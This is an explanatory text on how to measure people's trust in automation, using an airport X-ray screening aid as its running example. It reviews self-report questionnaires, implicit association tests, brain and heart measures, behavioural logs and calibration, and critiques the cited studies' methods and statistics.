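The argument from poor introspection is much weaker if Tom doesn't know why his trust fell, or has reactions he hasn't noticed, because every item is still a self-report. The experiment with the cold teacher suggests that a general dislike spreads to opinions about the parts, so Tom may mark the aid down for accuracy, clarity and usefulness because his colleague has turned him against it. Averaging those answers could give a good measure of his general feeling, but wouldn't show where it came from. An extra item can remind him of something he had forgotten to consider, such as the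 aid's record with knives, but filling a gap in his memory is easier than giving him access to the causes of his trust or to reactions he hasn't noticed.

A long list of questions could do harm for Ines, who has no settled opinion. In a second study, of 243 students choosing university courses, Wilson and Schooler asked some to analyse their reasons and others to rate every attribute of every course, which is close to what a questionnaire about the parts of trust requires. Both groups' choices then agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who had done neither. Rating all the attributes also seemed to make students' judgements more moderate, so they distinguished less between good and bad courses. The study measured what students chose afterwards, and nobody tested whether an average of the attribute ratings would have done better. The head of security therefore has reason to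 worry about an overall question at the end of a long questionnaire, but less reason to worry about the questionnaire score itself.

Good reasons to measure trust with several questions include reducing random error and covering more aspects of trust. Poor introspection is a reason only when people know the components of their trust but can't combine them into an overall rating.

### What to ask, and in what order

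The head of security should first ask about overall trust, before anything prompts the screener to analyse it: "On your last shift, how far could you count on the aid to find explosives?" She should keep the "I don't know" option for people like Ines, and she can ask a few people the same question again a week later. If their answers change a lot when little has happened in between, they may not have had much of an attitude to measure.

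Next she can ask what the screener saw, did or felt. For example, she can say, "Think of the last bag it framed. What was your first reaction, and what did you do?" Most people can answer this if she asks soon after the shift, and she can compare part of the answer with the log. She could also tell screeners beforehand to watch for their first reaction to each frame, although watching may change how they react. She can then ask for ratings of the parts, preferably about named functions.

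If she asks about reasons at all, she should do so at the end. "What do you think affected your answer?" makes it clear that she expects only a theory. She should avoid "How much did false alarms lower your trust?", because it suggests a believable cause and assumes that it had an effect. "Did your colleagues influence you?" will probably get a no, as the question about the position of the stockings did. She also shouldn't ask whether trust has changed since last month when she already has last month's rating.

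To find out what happened to Tom, she would do better to compare other people's ratings. If ratings fell in April for everyone who moved to the complaining colleague's lane but not for those who stayed on other lanes, the colleague is a more likely cause than the false alarms. If she can, she should randomly assign who works beside him in May.

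## Measuring attitudes to automation without asking about them

Tom's answers to the head of security depend on what he knows about himself and what he is willing to tell her. Psychologists have tried to avoid both limits by giving people a task and inferring an attitude from how they do it. The best-known task is the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast people sort words and pictures. Most research with it concerns attitudes to race and other social groups, but a few researchers have adapted it to robots, AI and automation.

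### How the Implicit Association Test works

Suppose Tom takes a version of the test that compares automation with humans. Pictures and words appear one at a time on a screen, and he sorts each by pressing a left or right key as quickly as he can. The words are good ("joyful") or bad ("nasty"), and the pictures show a machine or a person doing the same job. *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* (Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues, 2022) used pairs such as a delivery drone and a delivery boy, or an automated production line and one with human workers.

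The test has seven blocks:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Human | Automation |
| 2 | 20 | Good | Bad |
| 3 | 20 | Human or good | Automation or bad |
| 4 | 40 | Human or good | Automation or bad |
| 5 | 20 | Automation | Human |
| 6 | 20 | Automation or good | Human or bad |
| 7 | 40 | Automation or good | Human or bad |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice. In the other four, pictures and words alternate, so Tom has to keep two rules in mind at once. The test is based on the assumption that this is easier when he associates the categories that share a key. If he associates automation with bad things, he should be faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7. Half the participants should do the two pairings in the opposite order, so that practice doesn't favour one pairing.

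Suppose Tom takes 750 milliseconds on average when automation shares a key with bad words, and 870 when it shares a key with good words. The standard deviation of his response times across both pairings is 300 milliseconds. A simplified score is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

score = (870 − 750) ÷ 300 = 0.40

Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for people who are slow and erratic at everything. If Ines had a gap of 200 milliseconds but a standard deviation of 500, her score would also be 0.40.

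*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard scoring method. It leaves out any response that took more than ten seconds, and excludes people who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, because they were almost certainly pressing keys without looking.

### What a score of 0.40 means

The score shows that Tom sorted faster that day when automation shared a key with bad words. Fietta and colleagues would count anything above 0.2 as a preference for humans. But the score is a comparison, so Tom might think well of automation and even better of people, or he might dislike both.

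At most, the score measures how favourably he reacts to automation in general compared with people. That reaction might influence his trust in a particular machine, but the score doesn't measure his trust in the baggage aid, because the pictures show drones and production lines and nothing is at stake when he sorts them.

The head of security could replace the pictures with images of the aid, but Greenwald and colleagues warn against using the test for unfamiliar categories. People sort unfamiliar things slowly, which can make a category look disliked when it is only new. Ines, two weeks into the job, might seem to dislike the aid for this reason. Pictures that are hard to sort cause the same problem, and pictures of driverless cars are hard to sort because they look much like pictures of other cars.

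Researchers also disagree about whether a score of 0 means no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that, on tests of racial attitudes, the neutral point is about half a standard deviation higher. If screeners' scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, that would put the neutral point at 0.2 and halve Tom's apparent preference for humans. Greenwald and colleagues replied with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 people. They tested a theory that predicts how sets of three associations are related. Its predictions should hold only if 0 is the neutral point. Their estimate of the neutral point was −0.005. This is good evidence that 0 is neutral on the test in general, but a new version with badly chosen pictures could still have a different neutral point.

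Nor does the score show that Tom is unaware of his preference. By "implicit", Greenwald and colleagues mean only that the measurement is indirect.

### Implicit attitudes and trust in an X-ray aid

Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, applied the test to a task much like Tom's. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their propensity to trust machines and took an Implicit Association Test about automation. They then screened X-ray images with an automated aid whose performance was clearly good, ambiguous or clearly poor, and rated their trust in it.

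Questionnaire and test scores were not significantly correlated. When the aid's performance was ambiguous, people with more favourable implicit attitudes or a higher propensity to trust trusted it more, and the two effects were additive. When the aid's errors were obvious, the effects depended on each other, and people who scored high on both measures trusted it more.

It makes sense that general attitudes matter when a machine's record is hard to judge, and this fits Merritt and Ilgen's finding that propensity predicted trust only before people had used an aid. Real baggage screening most resembles the ambiguous condition, because screeners seldom learn what the aid has missed.

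The outcome in the 2013 study was trust as the participants themselves rated it, and the implicit scores could not have predicted those ratings if the ratings had been worthless. The study is therefore no reason to doubt what users say about how much they trust a system, although people often cite its title as one. It gives the head of security a reason to doubt Tom's explanation for his falling trust, but no reason to doubt that it has fallen to 3.

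Even the evidence about why people trust machines is indirect. A questionnaire about readiness to trust machines and a test of whether people associate them with good or bad could give unrelated results because they measure different things, or because the test is noisy. To show that people don't know what affects their trust, a researcher would have to ask them and compare their answers with the real influences. Participants might have mentioned a general dislike of machines if anyone had asked, since people in other experiments predicted the pattern of their own results on implicit tests fairly well.

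No one appears to have published a direct replication of Merritt and colleagues' study. The result for ambiguous performance is most worth retesting, with a larger sample and a direct question about whether people prefer automation or humans.

### Implicit attitudes to robots and AI

Later studies have mostly found that people favour humans over machines on the test. *Implicit Attitudes Toward Robots* (Sanders, Schafer and colleagues, 2016) compared the test with self-report and, according to Fietta and colleagues, found more positive associations with humans than with robots.

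*Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?* describes a 2016 experiment in which people took the implicit test before working with robots of three shapes, some reliable and some unreliable. The test again showed reservations about trusting a robot over a human. Questionnaire scores afterwards depended on how reliable the robot had been and on whether people had chosen it themselves. Because people took the implicit test before the robots had done anything, the experiment doesn't show whether implicit attitudes also respond to a robot's performance.

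Fietta and colleagues reported the most striking gap between the two kinds of measure. In their online study of 829 people, 70% gave a positive opinion of AI when asked. On the implicit test, which compared AI with humans, 77% scored above 0.2, favouring humans, and only 6% favoured AI. The researchers also sorted people into positive, neutral and negative groups on each measure, and 87% fell into different groups on the two. The researchers attribute this to unconscious and innate biases.

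A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the direct question was about AI alone, while the test compared AI with humans. Someone who likes AI but likes people more would answer both honestly and still count as having conflicting attitudes. Fietta and colleagues acknowledge that the measures were not closely matched, and suggest asking people how good it is to use AI rather than humans for particular jobs, such as delivering packages.

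The 87% figure is also less informative than it sounds. Given the group sizes on each measure, about 108 people would have matched by chance, and 106 did. A person's group on one measure was therefore almost no help in predicting their group on the other. This could mean that people have separate attitudes, or that many of them were careless, as each received ten US cents for the whole session. On both measures, however, people who worked in AI were more favourable to it, and women were less favourable than men.

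Studies of robots have found little relationship between implicit and explicit attitudes. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, observed a weak negative correlation between the two among 53 people. With so few people, even a correlation of −0.2 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.07, so the result is not good evidence that the relationship is negative.

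*Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) compared a tracked vehicle with Spot, a robot that resembles a dog. The 113 students who took part responded in 877 milliseconds on average when Spot shared a key with good words, and in 939 when the tracked vehicle did. Their test scores were almost unrelated to their answers on two questionnaires about robots (correlations of 0.05 and −0.09). The paper treats this as a sign that the test reveals attitudes that self-reports miss. However, the questionnaires measured attitudes to robots in general, while the test measured which of two robots people preferred. Someone can dislike all robots and still prefer the one that looks like a dog. A fair comparison would have required asking the students directly which robot they liked better.

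The same paper describes Lee and Yen's earlier study of service robots, in which test scores did correlate with self-reported attitudes and with people's intentions to use the robots. *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the implicit association test* (2005) found an average correlation of 0.24 between test scores and self-reports across 126 studies on many subjects. If the test had a reliability of 0.50 and the questionnaires 0.80, random error alone would reduce a true correlation of 0.38 to 0.24. Researchers should therefore expect weak correlations even when people are well aware of their attitudes.

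### Objections to the test and replies

Critics object that the same person often gets different scores on different days. Greenwald and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.50 between two sittings across 58 studies. The parts of a single test agree much better, with an average internal consistency of 0.80, so the test must measure something real that changes from one sitting to the next.

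If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across screeners, a reliability of 0.50 implies a typical error of about 0.28. Tom's score of 0.40 might easily have been 0.1 on another day. Greenwald and colleagues agree that one sitting can't diagnose an individual, but they consider the test reliable enough to compare groups or study correlations. They compare it to blood pressure, which researchers measure several times and average. The average of eight tests taken over two years had a reliability of 0.89, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from 0.50. That would be acceptable for a clinical diagnosis, but few employers would want to test each screener eight times.

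The test also predicts behaviour weakly, and estimates vary widely. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) found an average correlation of 0.27 with behaviour, judgements and bodily responses, compared with 0.36 for self-report. It also found that self-report was less predictive on socially sensitive topics, where people may hide their views. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* later found an average correlation of 0.08 across 250 outcomes, and 0.10 for a version of the test without a comparison category. A researcher would need about 100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27, but about 1,250 for one of 0.08.

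Defenders blame poor research methods for some of the low estimates. Kurdi and Seitchik (2018) found that test scores correlated with behaviour at 0.37 in the studies with the strongest methods and at 0.02 in those with the weakest. They also criticise researchers for regularly ignoring measurement error. This reasonably defends the test as a research tool, but it doesn't make an ordinary score more accurate.

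In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), critics and defenders of indirect measures worked together to test 2,114 White Americans, using several of these measures and statistical models that allow for measurement error. Self-report explained about 45% of the variance in discriminatory behaviour in the laboratory, and the indirect measures explained about a further 2.5%.

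Some critics think even 2.5% is too high. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) points out that the implicit attitude in the model came mainly from two versions of the test that differed only in their pictures. Scores on the two versions could overlap because both reflect an attitude, or because both reflect how people handle that kind of sorting task. When Replication Index allowed for this and for two similar overlaps among the other measures, a model with a single attitude behind all the measures fitted very well (CFI 0.994, RMSEA 0.017). Under another set of assumptions, implicit and explicit attitudes were distinct but correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.41 in the published model.

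Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes*, also disputes the modelling. Two measures of the same attitude can each add to the other's predictive power simply because neither is perfect, so a small contribution from the implicit test doesn't prove that people have a second, hidden attitude.

Evidence is mixed on whether implicit attitudes matter more when people must act without time to reflect, as on a busy lane. The joint project found some support for this: indirect measures predicted behaviour better among people with weaker executive function, roughly the ability to control one's thoughts and actions. But *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,108 studies by Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton, found few systematic differences in the effects of attitudes on behaviours under more and less conscious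 control. Both kinds of attitude had small independent effects, and the effect of explicit attitudes was larger.

Much of this evidence is about race and other social groups, so the exact figures may not apply to automation. But the test's main advantage over a questionnaire should be smaller for a baggage aid, which is a less embarrassing subject.

### The same event with two labels

Researchers can measure attitudes indirectly without using reaction times. In *Autonomy bias*, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024) showed 1,133 people eight short videos of pedestrians meeting cars at crossings. All the cars had human drivers, but for each participant the researchers described a random half of the videos as showing self-driving cars. Participants rated how well the car gave way, and how safe and comfortable the pedestrian would feel.

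On average, people rated a crossing as slightly less safe and comfortable when they thought the car was driving itself. Gill and colleagues estimated that a self-driving car would have to leave pedestrians an extra 0.4 seconds to offset this bias for the average person, and an extra 3.7 seconds to offset it for 85% of people. The bias was strongly related to the attitudes people reported, but not identical to them.

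The method has a clear advantage over sorting words. The videos were the same whatever the label, so random assignment lets researchers attribute the average difference in ratings to the label. The result is also in units an engineer can use. Estimates for individuals must be much rougher, because each person saw only about four videos with each label.

The head of security could adapt this without deceiving anyone. She could ask an experienced screener to draw frames on a set of old X-ray images, and keep the images on which the screener and the aid had framed the same object. She could then show these to other screeners, telling them truthfully either that a colleague had framed the object or that the aid had. If they chose to search more of the bags when told that a colleague had framed the object, they would be giving the same advice less weight when it came from the aid.

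### Signals from the body and the brain

Researchers have also looked for signs of trust in heart rate, eye movements and brain activity, because they can record these continuously without interrupting the task. The results have been inconsistent. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a self-driving golf cart in which heart rate, behaviour and self-reported trust showed little agreement. In another experiment, drivers spent more time watching an automated parking system that they said they trusted less. Watching a machine is more clearly connected with distrusting it than a faster heartbeat is, because stress or a heavy workload can also raise heart rate.

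Stites and colleagues looked for a sign of trust in the brain's response to a machine's mistakes. They placed electrodes on the scalps of 24 people and averaged the electrical activity recorded after many similar events, which cancels out most unrelated activity. The participants first did a flanker task, in which they saw five letters, such as HHSHH, and pressed a key for the middle one. The surrounding letters make errors more likely, and errors produce well-known brain responses.

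The participants then watched what they believed was a machine learning algorithm do the task. A white letter appeared, followed by the algorithm's answer in yellow. They watched four blocks of 160 trials. The algorithm was right 90% of the time in two blocks and 60% of the time in the other two. In one block at each accuracy level, it was more accurate with one letter than the other. After each block, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

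Stites and colleagues examined three brain responses:

- The earliest, 125 to 175 milliseconds after the algorithm's answer, did not differ between right and wrong answers.
- The second, at 200 to 250 milliseconds, was larger after wrong answers, but it made no difference how reliable the algorithm was.
- The last, at 500 to 700 milliseconds, was larger after the reliable algorithm's errors than after the unreliable one's.

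The last response resembles one seen after rare and surprising events, and errors were rarer in the reliable blocks. Trust ratings also distinguished the two levels of reliability and took only a few seconds per block to collect.

To find out whether any of the responses reflected trust, Stites and colleagues correlated each one with the trust ratings in each block. Only one of the 12 correlations was significant. In the block where the algorithm was right 60% of the time and more accurate with one letter, people with a smaller late response to errors reported more trust (a correlation of −0.49). The published p-value, 0.032 after correction for four tests, matches a one-sided test. An ordinary two-sided test gives about 0.064 with the same correction and 0.19 with a correction for all 12, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

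De Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) had reported a different relationship in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, using a similar task with arrows instead of letters. People who trusted the algorithm more had a larger second brain response to its errors, perhaps because the errors surprised them more. Stites and colleagues did not replicate this result. They suggest the change from arrows to letters may have affected the responses, but a useful sign of trust should not depend on a detail like that.

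The task also posed no risk to participants and never required them to decide whether to follow the algorithm's advice, as Stites and colleagues acknowledge. By Lee and See's definition, participants probably had no occasion to trust it.

No known brain response is specific to trust. Researchers who want to measure trust with a brain signal must therefore first show that the signal changes with another indicator of trust, such as ratings or reliance. If they use ratings, they have to assume that people can report how much they trust a machine, so they can't also dismiss self-reports as too unreliable to use. If the signal and the ratings later disagree, nothing in the signal shows which one is wrong.

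Brain responses could still help answer narrower questions. The second response seems to show whether someone has noticed an error, and the late one whether the error was unexpected. A researcher could use them to study which mistakes people overlook, without treating either response as a measure of trust.

### When an implicit measure is worth its cost

The Implicit Association Test is fairly easy to set up because it runs in ordinary survey software. *Implementing multiple implicit association tests in Qualtrics* (Ream, Woodcock and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions for putting several tests in one survey. The greater demands are the participants' time and the work of choosing and testing the pictures. The military version took about ten minutes per person, so testing forty screeners once would take nearly seven hours of staff time.

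The head of security should not use the test for her monthly survey. It would measure attitudes to automation in general, and one sitting would be too unreliable to judge Tom's attitude. Repeating it could also mislead her, because people's first scores tend to be more extreme than their later ones. If she tested screeners before and after a training course, the average might move towards 0 even if the course had no effect. To allow for this, she would need a group that took both tests but not the course, or a practice test for everyone beforehand.

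An implicit measure makes more sense for a researcher who can test several hundred people and wants to know why some people trust a machine more than others do before they have much evidence about it. It may also be worth trying where people have strong reasons to hide their views, such as in a company whose managers have staked their careers on a new system. In both cases, the researcher should also ask a direct question that makes the same comparison as the test. If the test compares automation with humans, the question could be "Would you rather have a person or a machine do this job?" The test is worth ten minutes of each person's time only if it predicts something useful that the answer to the direct question does not.

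## Checking trust scores against what people do

The head of security can use the baggage aid's log to see how her screeners act, independently of their survey answers. In April, Tom's trust rating fell from 5 to 3, but he searched 80% of the bags the aid framed, the same share as in March. His rating may still be accurate, because trust is only one influence on what he does.

### What to count

People can depend on an alarm system in two ways. They can act on its alerts or advice, which researchers call compliance, or they can take its silence to mean that all is well, for which many researchers reserve the word "reliance". At the airport, compliance means searching the bags that the aid frames, and reliance means passing the ones it doesn't.

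The usual measure of compliance is the share of alerts that a person follows, but Tom might have searched many of the flagged bags anyway. Kohn and colleagues describe a stricter method, in which people make their own judgement first and researchers count only the cases where the machine's answer differs from theirs. Suppose Tom looks at 100 images before the frames appear and decides to search 70 of the bags. The aid then frames all 100, and he decides to search ten more. He has followed 80% of the alerts, but he changed his decision in only 10 of the 30 cases where the aid's answer differed from his, or 33%.

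How much screeners rely on the aid when it frames nothing is harder to measure. Nearly all bags are harmless, so even a screener who ignores the aid will pass nearly all the unframed ones. To measure this reliance, the head of security needs test images containing weapons that the aid misses.

| Behaviour | What to count | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Framed bags searched, ideally only those the screener would otherwise have passed | Workload, the stakes, how easy the weapon is to see |
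| Reliance on silence | Test weapons passed when the aid draws no frame | Workload, skill at recognising weapons |
| Verification | How often the screener opens a second X-ray view before deciding | The time a check takes, boredom |
| Taking over | How often the screener switches the aid off, and for how long | Self-confidence, the effort of switching |
| Delegation | How often the screener lets the aid clear a bag he could have checked himself | Self-confidence, the type of task |

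Verification and taking over are signs of distrust, while the other three are signs of trust. None of them measures trust alone. Behavior also depends on workload and on the stakes, and Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on themselves when the risk is high. How often people check also depends on how burdensome checking is, so some experimenters attach a penalty to it. In one study of a health aid, each check took participants 30 seconds. If a second view takes Tom only one second, he may open it for every bag and still trust the aid.

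Some researchers instead measure how quickly people respond. A quick decision to follow advice suggests trust, but so does a slow reaction when the automation fails, because the person may not have been watching. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on reaction times as mixed.

### Trust minus self-confidence

The best-known explanation for the gap between trust and behaviour comes from Lee and Moray's 1994 experiment, which Drzakowski (2005) describes in detail in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, and could switch each one between automatic and manual control at any time. After participants had got used to the plant, Lee and Moray introduced faults in one pump, some affecting only its automatic control and others only its manual control. For each pump and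 the heater, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

When a fault made manual control worse, people's self-confidence fell, their trust in the automation rose and they used the automation more. For each pump and the heater, the difference between a person's trust and self-confidence was related to how much they used the automation. But in 25% of the early trials and 13% of the later ones, people used manual control even though their trust was higher than their self-confidence. Lee and Moray thought these people might have been experimenting to see what would happen.

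Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, explains most of the variation in automation use with a time-series model that includes people's fixed preferences for automatic or manual control as well as their trust and self-confidence. In another of Lee's experiments, people monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, which supports using verification as a sign of distrust.

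Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned the idea into a formula:

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

In Gao and Lee's model, someone using manual control switches to automatic only when this preference rises far enough above zero, and switches back only when it falls far enough below zero. This is consistent with an experiment in which 24 people mostly spent either all or none of each four-minute trial in automatic mode. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in use, although they had chosen some of its settings to fit the same data.

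Suppose a screener can switch the baggage aid on or off, and works without it when her confidence in her own eyes exceeds her trust in the aid by more than 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. She rates her trust at 60 and her confidence at 75, so she works without the aid. After a week of false alarms, her trust falls to 50. The gap has grown from 15 points to 25, but her behaviour is the same, even though the questionnaire correctly measured the drop in trust.

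The log can also show a large change in her use of the aid when her trust hasn't changed. If her trust stays at 60 but her self-confidence drops to 45 because she missed two knives in a test, the difference becomes +15 and she switches the aid on.

Self-confidence can also hide the effect of trust when researchers compare people. The first screener, with a trust of 60 and a self-confidence of 75, would not use the aid, while a colleague with a trust of 50 and a self-confidence of 35 would, despite trusting it less. Each might still use it more on days when their own trust is higher, so researchers who follow people over time can find a strong relationship between trust and use even when they find none by comparing people with each other.

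The subtraction is crude because a 60 for trust need not be as strong as a 60 for self-confidence. It may also apply mainly to automation that people switch on themselves. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, describes a small body of research suggesting that people make that choice based on a combination of trust and self-confidence, not on accuracy or task difficulty. When automation is always present, accuracy, difficulty and experience all affect how much people depend on it. If the airport leaves the aid on all day, the head of security can expect self-confidence to explain only part of how much people depend on it.

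### Studies that measured both

Comparisons between people have mostly found weak relationships between trust scores and behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations and found them "quite low" on average. According to Kohn and colleagues, Wiegmann and colleagues (2001) found that self-reported trust and behaviour were correlated and both responded to changes in a machine's reliability, but did not match well. This can happen if, for example, trust ratings fall by a third when an aid gets worse but people use it only a tenth less.

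Drzakowski, who later published as Merritt, tested this on a task similar to the screeners'. In her study, 253 students searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives with help available from an automated detector. For some students, the detector was right 85% of the time. For the others, it was right 65% of the time and also broke down on about a quarter of bags. The first 129 students could choose whether to use the detector, but so few did that she made it run on every image for the rest.

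Among those 129, trust measured before the task predicted use with a standardized coefficient of 0.32. Students whose trust was one standard deviation higher used the detector about a third of a standard deviation more, at the same level of self-confidence. The coefficient was 0.39 for trust measured after the task. Both are reasonably large, but mixing a good detector with a bad one probably raised them, so the relationship could be weaker at an airport with one aid.

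Self-confidence had no significant effect (−0.11 in the model with trust before the task), which seems to contradict Lee and Moray, but the data are compatible with a coefficient as strong as −0.28. Drzakowski's main test was also for an interaction, in which the effect of trust would depend on self-confidence. Under simple subtraction, trust would instead raise use and self-confidence would lower it, each by a fixed amount.

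Students' use of the detector correlated more strongly with how much they liked it (0.61) than with how much they trusted it. When Drzakowski put liking and trust in the same analysis, trust was no longer significantly related to use. But students rated their liking after the task, so using the detector may have made them like it.

In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, Hass (2019) showed 244 students 100 photographs of skin. For each photograph, they either judged for themselves whether it showed cancer or left the decision to a program that was right 60% of the time. Personality and beliefs about control predicted some of the students' trust ratings but explained at most 9% of the variance. None of these traits correlated significantly with how often students used the program.

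| Measure | Correlation with use of the program |
|---|---|
| Jian scale, reworded to ask about "automation" | 0.06 |
| Six items on trust in this program, after five practice images | 0.14 |
| The same six items, after the task | 0.62 |
| A single rating of trust, after the task | 0.44 |
| Two ratings of self-confidence, after the task | −0.43 and −0.36 |

The correlations rise as the questions get closer to the behaviour. The questions on the reworded Jian scale were about automation in general, which includes lifts and cash machines, so it is unsurprising that they did not predict use of one skin-cancer program. But the 0.62 correlation is not a prediction, because the students had already made their choices. Someone who had just left 80 photographs to the program might conclude that they must trust it. The students left only about 36% of the photographs to the program, but this was not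 obviously a mistake, because they were right about 67% of those they judged themselves.

In Hass's data, six items tracked use better than what appears to be a single item (0.62 against 0.44), with both answered after the task. With 244 people, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If both measured exactly the same attitude, the single rating would have to be about half as reliable as the six items to produce this gap. The six items also asked about the program's competence and whether people could depend on it, which may be closer to the decision to use it than a general question about trust. However, Lee and Moray used one rating of trust and one of self-confidence for each control, and these followed changes in behaviour well. A fairer test for AI advice would randomly assign people to answer one item or several before they see any advice, then count how often they change their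 own answer to follow it.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, measured general trust, trust after each trial and several kinds of behaviour. Seventeen military aviators did four simulated flying tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could hand any task to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. A computer recorded how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted (delegation) and how often they did so after a prompt (compliance).

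Aviators who scored higher on propensity to trust machines also gave higher trust ratings on the Jian scale after the trials. Neither measure significantly predicted any of the behaviours, with p-values from 0.39 to 0.99 for delegation and compliance. Delegation depended more on the kind of task, as aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

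Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, and that researchers should move beyond questionnaires, but their sample of 17 aviators is too small to support this. They report no correlations between trust and use, but in a simple comparison with that many people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Repeating the trials measures each aviator more precisely but does not make the sample larger. The study shows that workload and the type of task can have effects large enough to see even in a small group, but it cannot rule out an effect of trust.

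Parasuraman and Riley warned that automation use is hard to predict because the influences on it interact and people differ so much. The head of security should therefore expect a low correlation, and she can't use it alone as evidence against her questionnaire.

### Reading a mismatch

When a trust score doesn't match the log, the head of security should look for ordinary explanations before deciding that someone has misreported their trust. Tom's case shows a sensible order for checking these explanations.

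First, she should check that the question and the behaviour concern the same task and the same time. Tom's rating of 3 was about the aid in general at the end of April, while the 80% covered every framed bag that month. If she asks about explosives on his last shift, she should compare his answer with what he did about explosives alarms on that shift. She should also find out whether he had a choice or had been told to search framed bags.

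She can also ask Tom about his self-confidence, with a question such as "How sure are you that you would find explosives without the aid?" If his confidence in his own eyes fell along with his trust in the aid, he had no more reason than before to ignore its frames. To check the effect of workload, she can compare busy hours with quiet ones, since he may follow alarms mainly when the queue is long. She can also look at how he treats advice from people, because a screener who ignores frames may simply dislike taking advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants X-ray advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and found that they often neglected both.

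The reliability of both measures also matters. A fall of two points on one question could be partly chance, and behaviour is noisy too. If a screener follows 70% of alarms in the long run, his rate over 20 bags could easily be between 50% and 90%. Suppose screeners' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The reliability of the observed rates is then only about 0.5 with 20 bags each, and about 0.83 with 100. If the trust score has a reliability of 0.8 and the behaviour 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as about 0.19.

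She should suspect that Tom's rating is wrong only if the mismatch remains after all this. Even then, she needs to find out whether he doesn't know how much he trusts the aid or doesn't want to say. If ratings change when someone from outside the airport collects them, reluctance is the more likely reason.

### Judging calibration

To find out whether trust is well placed, the head of security must separate the cases where the aid is right from those where it is wrong. She can do this with test images because she knows what is in them. Suppose Ana and Ben each see 40 framed images, 20 of which contain a bomb. For each image, they rate from 1 to 7 how much they could count on the frame, then decide whether to search the bag.

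| | Frame is right | Frame is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's searches | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 65% |
| Ana's average trust in the frame | 5.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Ben's searches | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Ben's average trust in the frame | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Ana and Ben have identical overall figures, but Ana trusts and follows the aid more when it is right, while Ben trusts and follows it equally whether it is right or wrong. Training in how to recognise false alarms might help Ben. Telling him to trust the aid more would make him search more harmless bags as well as more bags that contain bombs.

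Drzakowski similarly counted how often the 124 students who had to use the detector overruled it when it was wrong. Students who trusted it more after the task had overruled fewer of its errors (a standardized coefficient of −0.36). Trust may have made them less watchful, or they may have trusted the detector because they hadn't noticed its errors. Trust measured before the task had a weaker, non-significant effect (−0.15), so the study can't rule out the second explanation.

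Ana's good result may also come more from her eyesight than from her judgement of the aid. To find out, the head of security needs to test her on a comparable set of images without frames. If she searches 16 of 20 bags with bombs and 2 of 20 harmless bags unaided, the frames have led her to find two more bombs but also to search six more harmless bags, which an airport would probably accept.

The same comparison can help explain why screeners miss bombs. Suppose the forty screeners find an average of 12 bombs in 20 images with the aid switched off, but only 7 in 20 similar images when it is on and draws no frame. They are probably looking less carefully because the aid hasn't marked anything. If they find 12 both times, they are missing the other bombs because they don't recognise them, and lowering their trust in the aid won't help.
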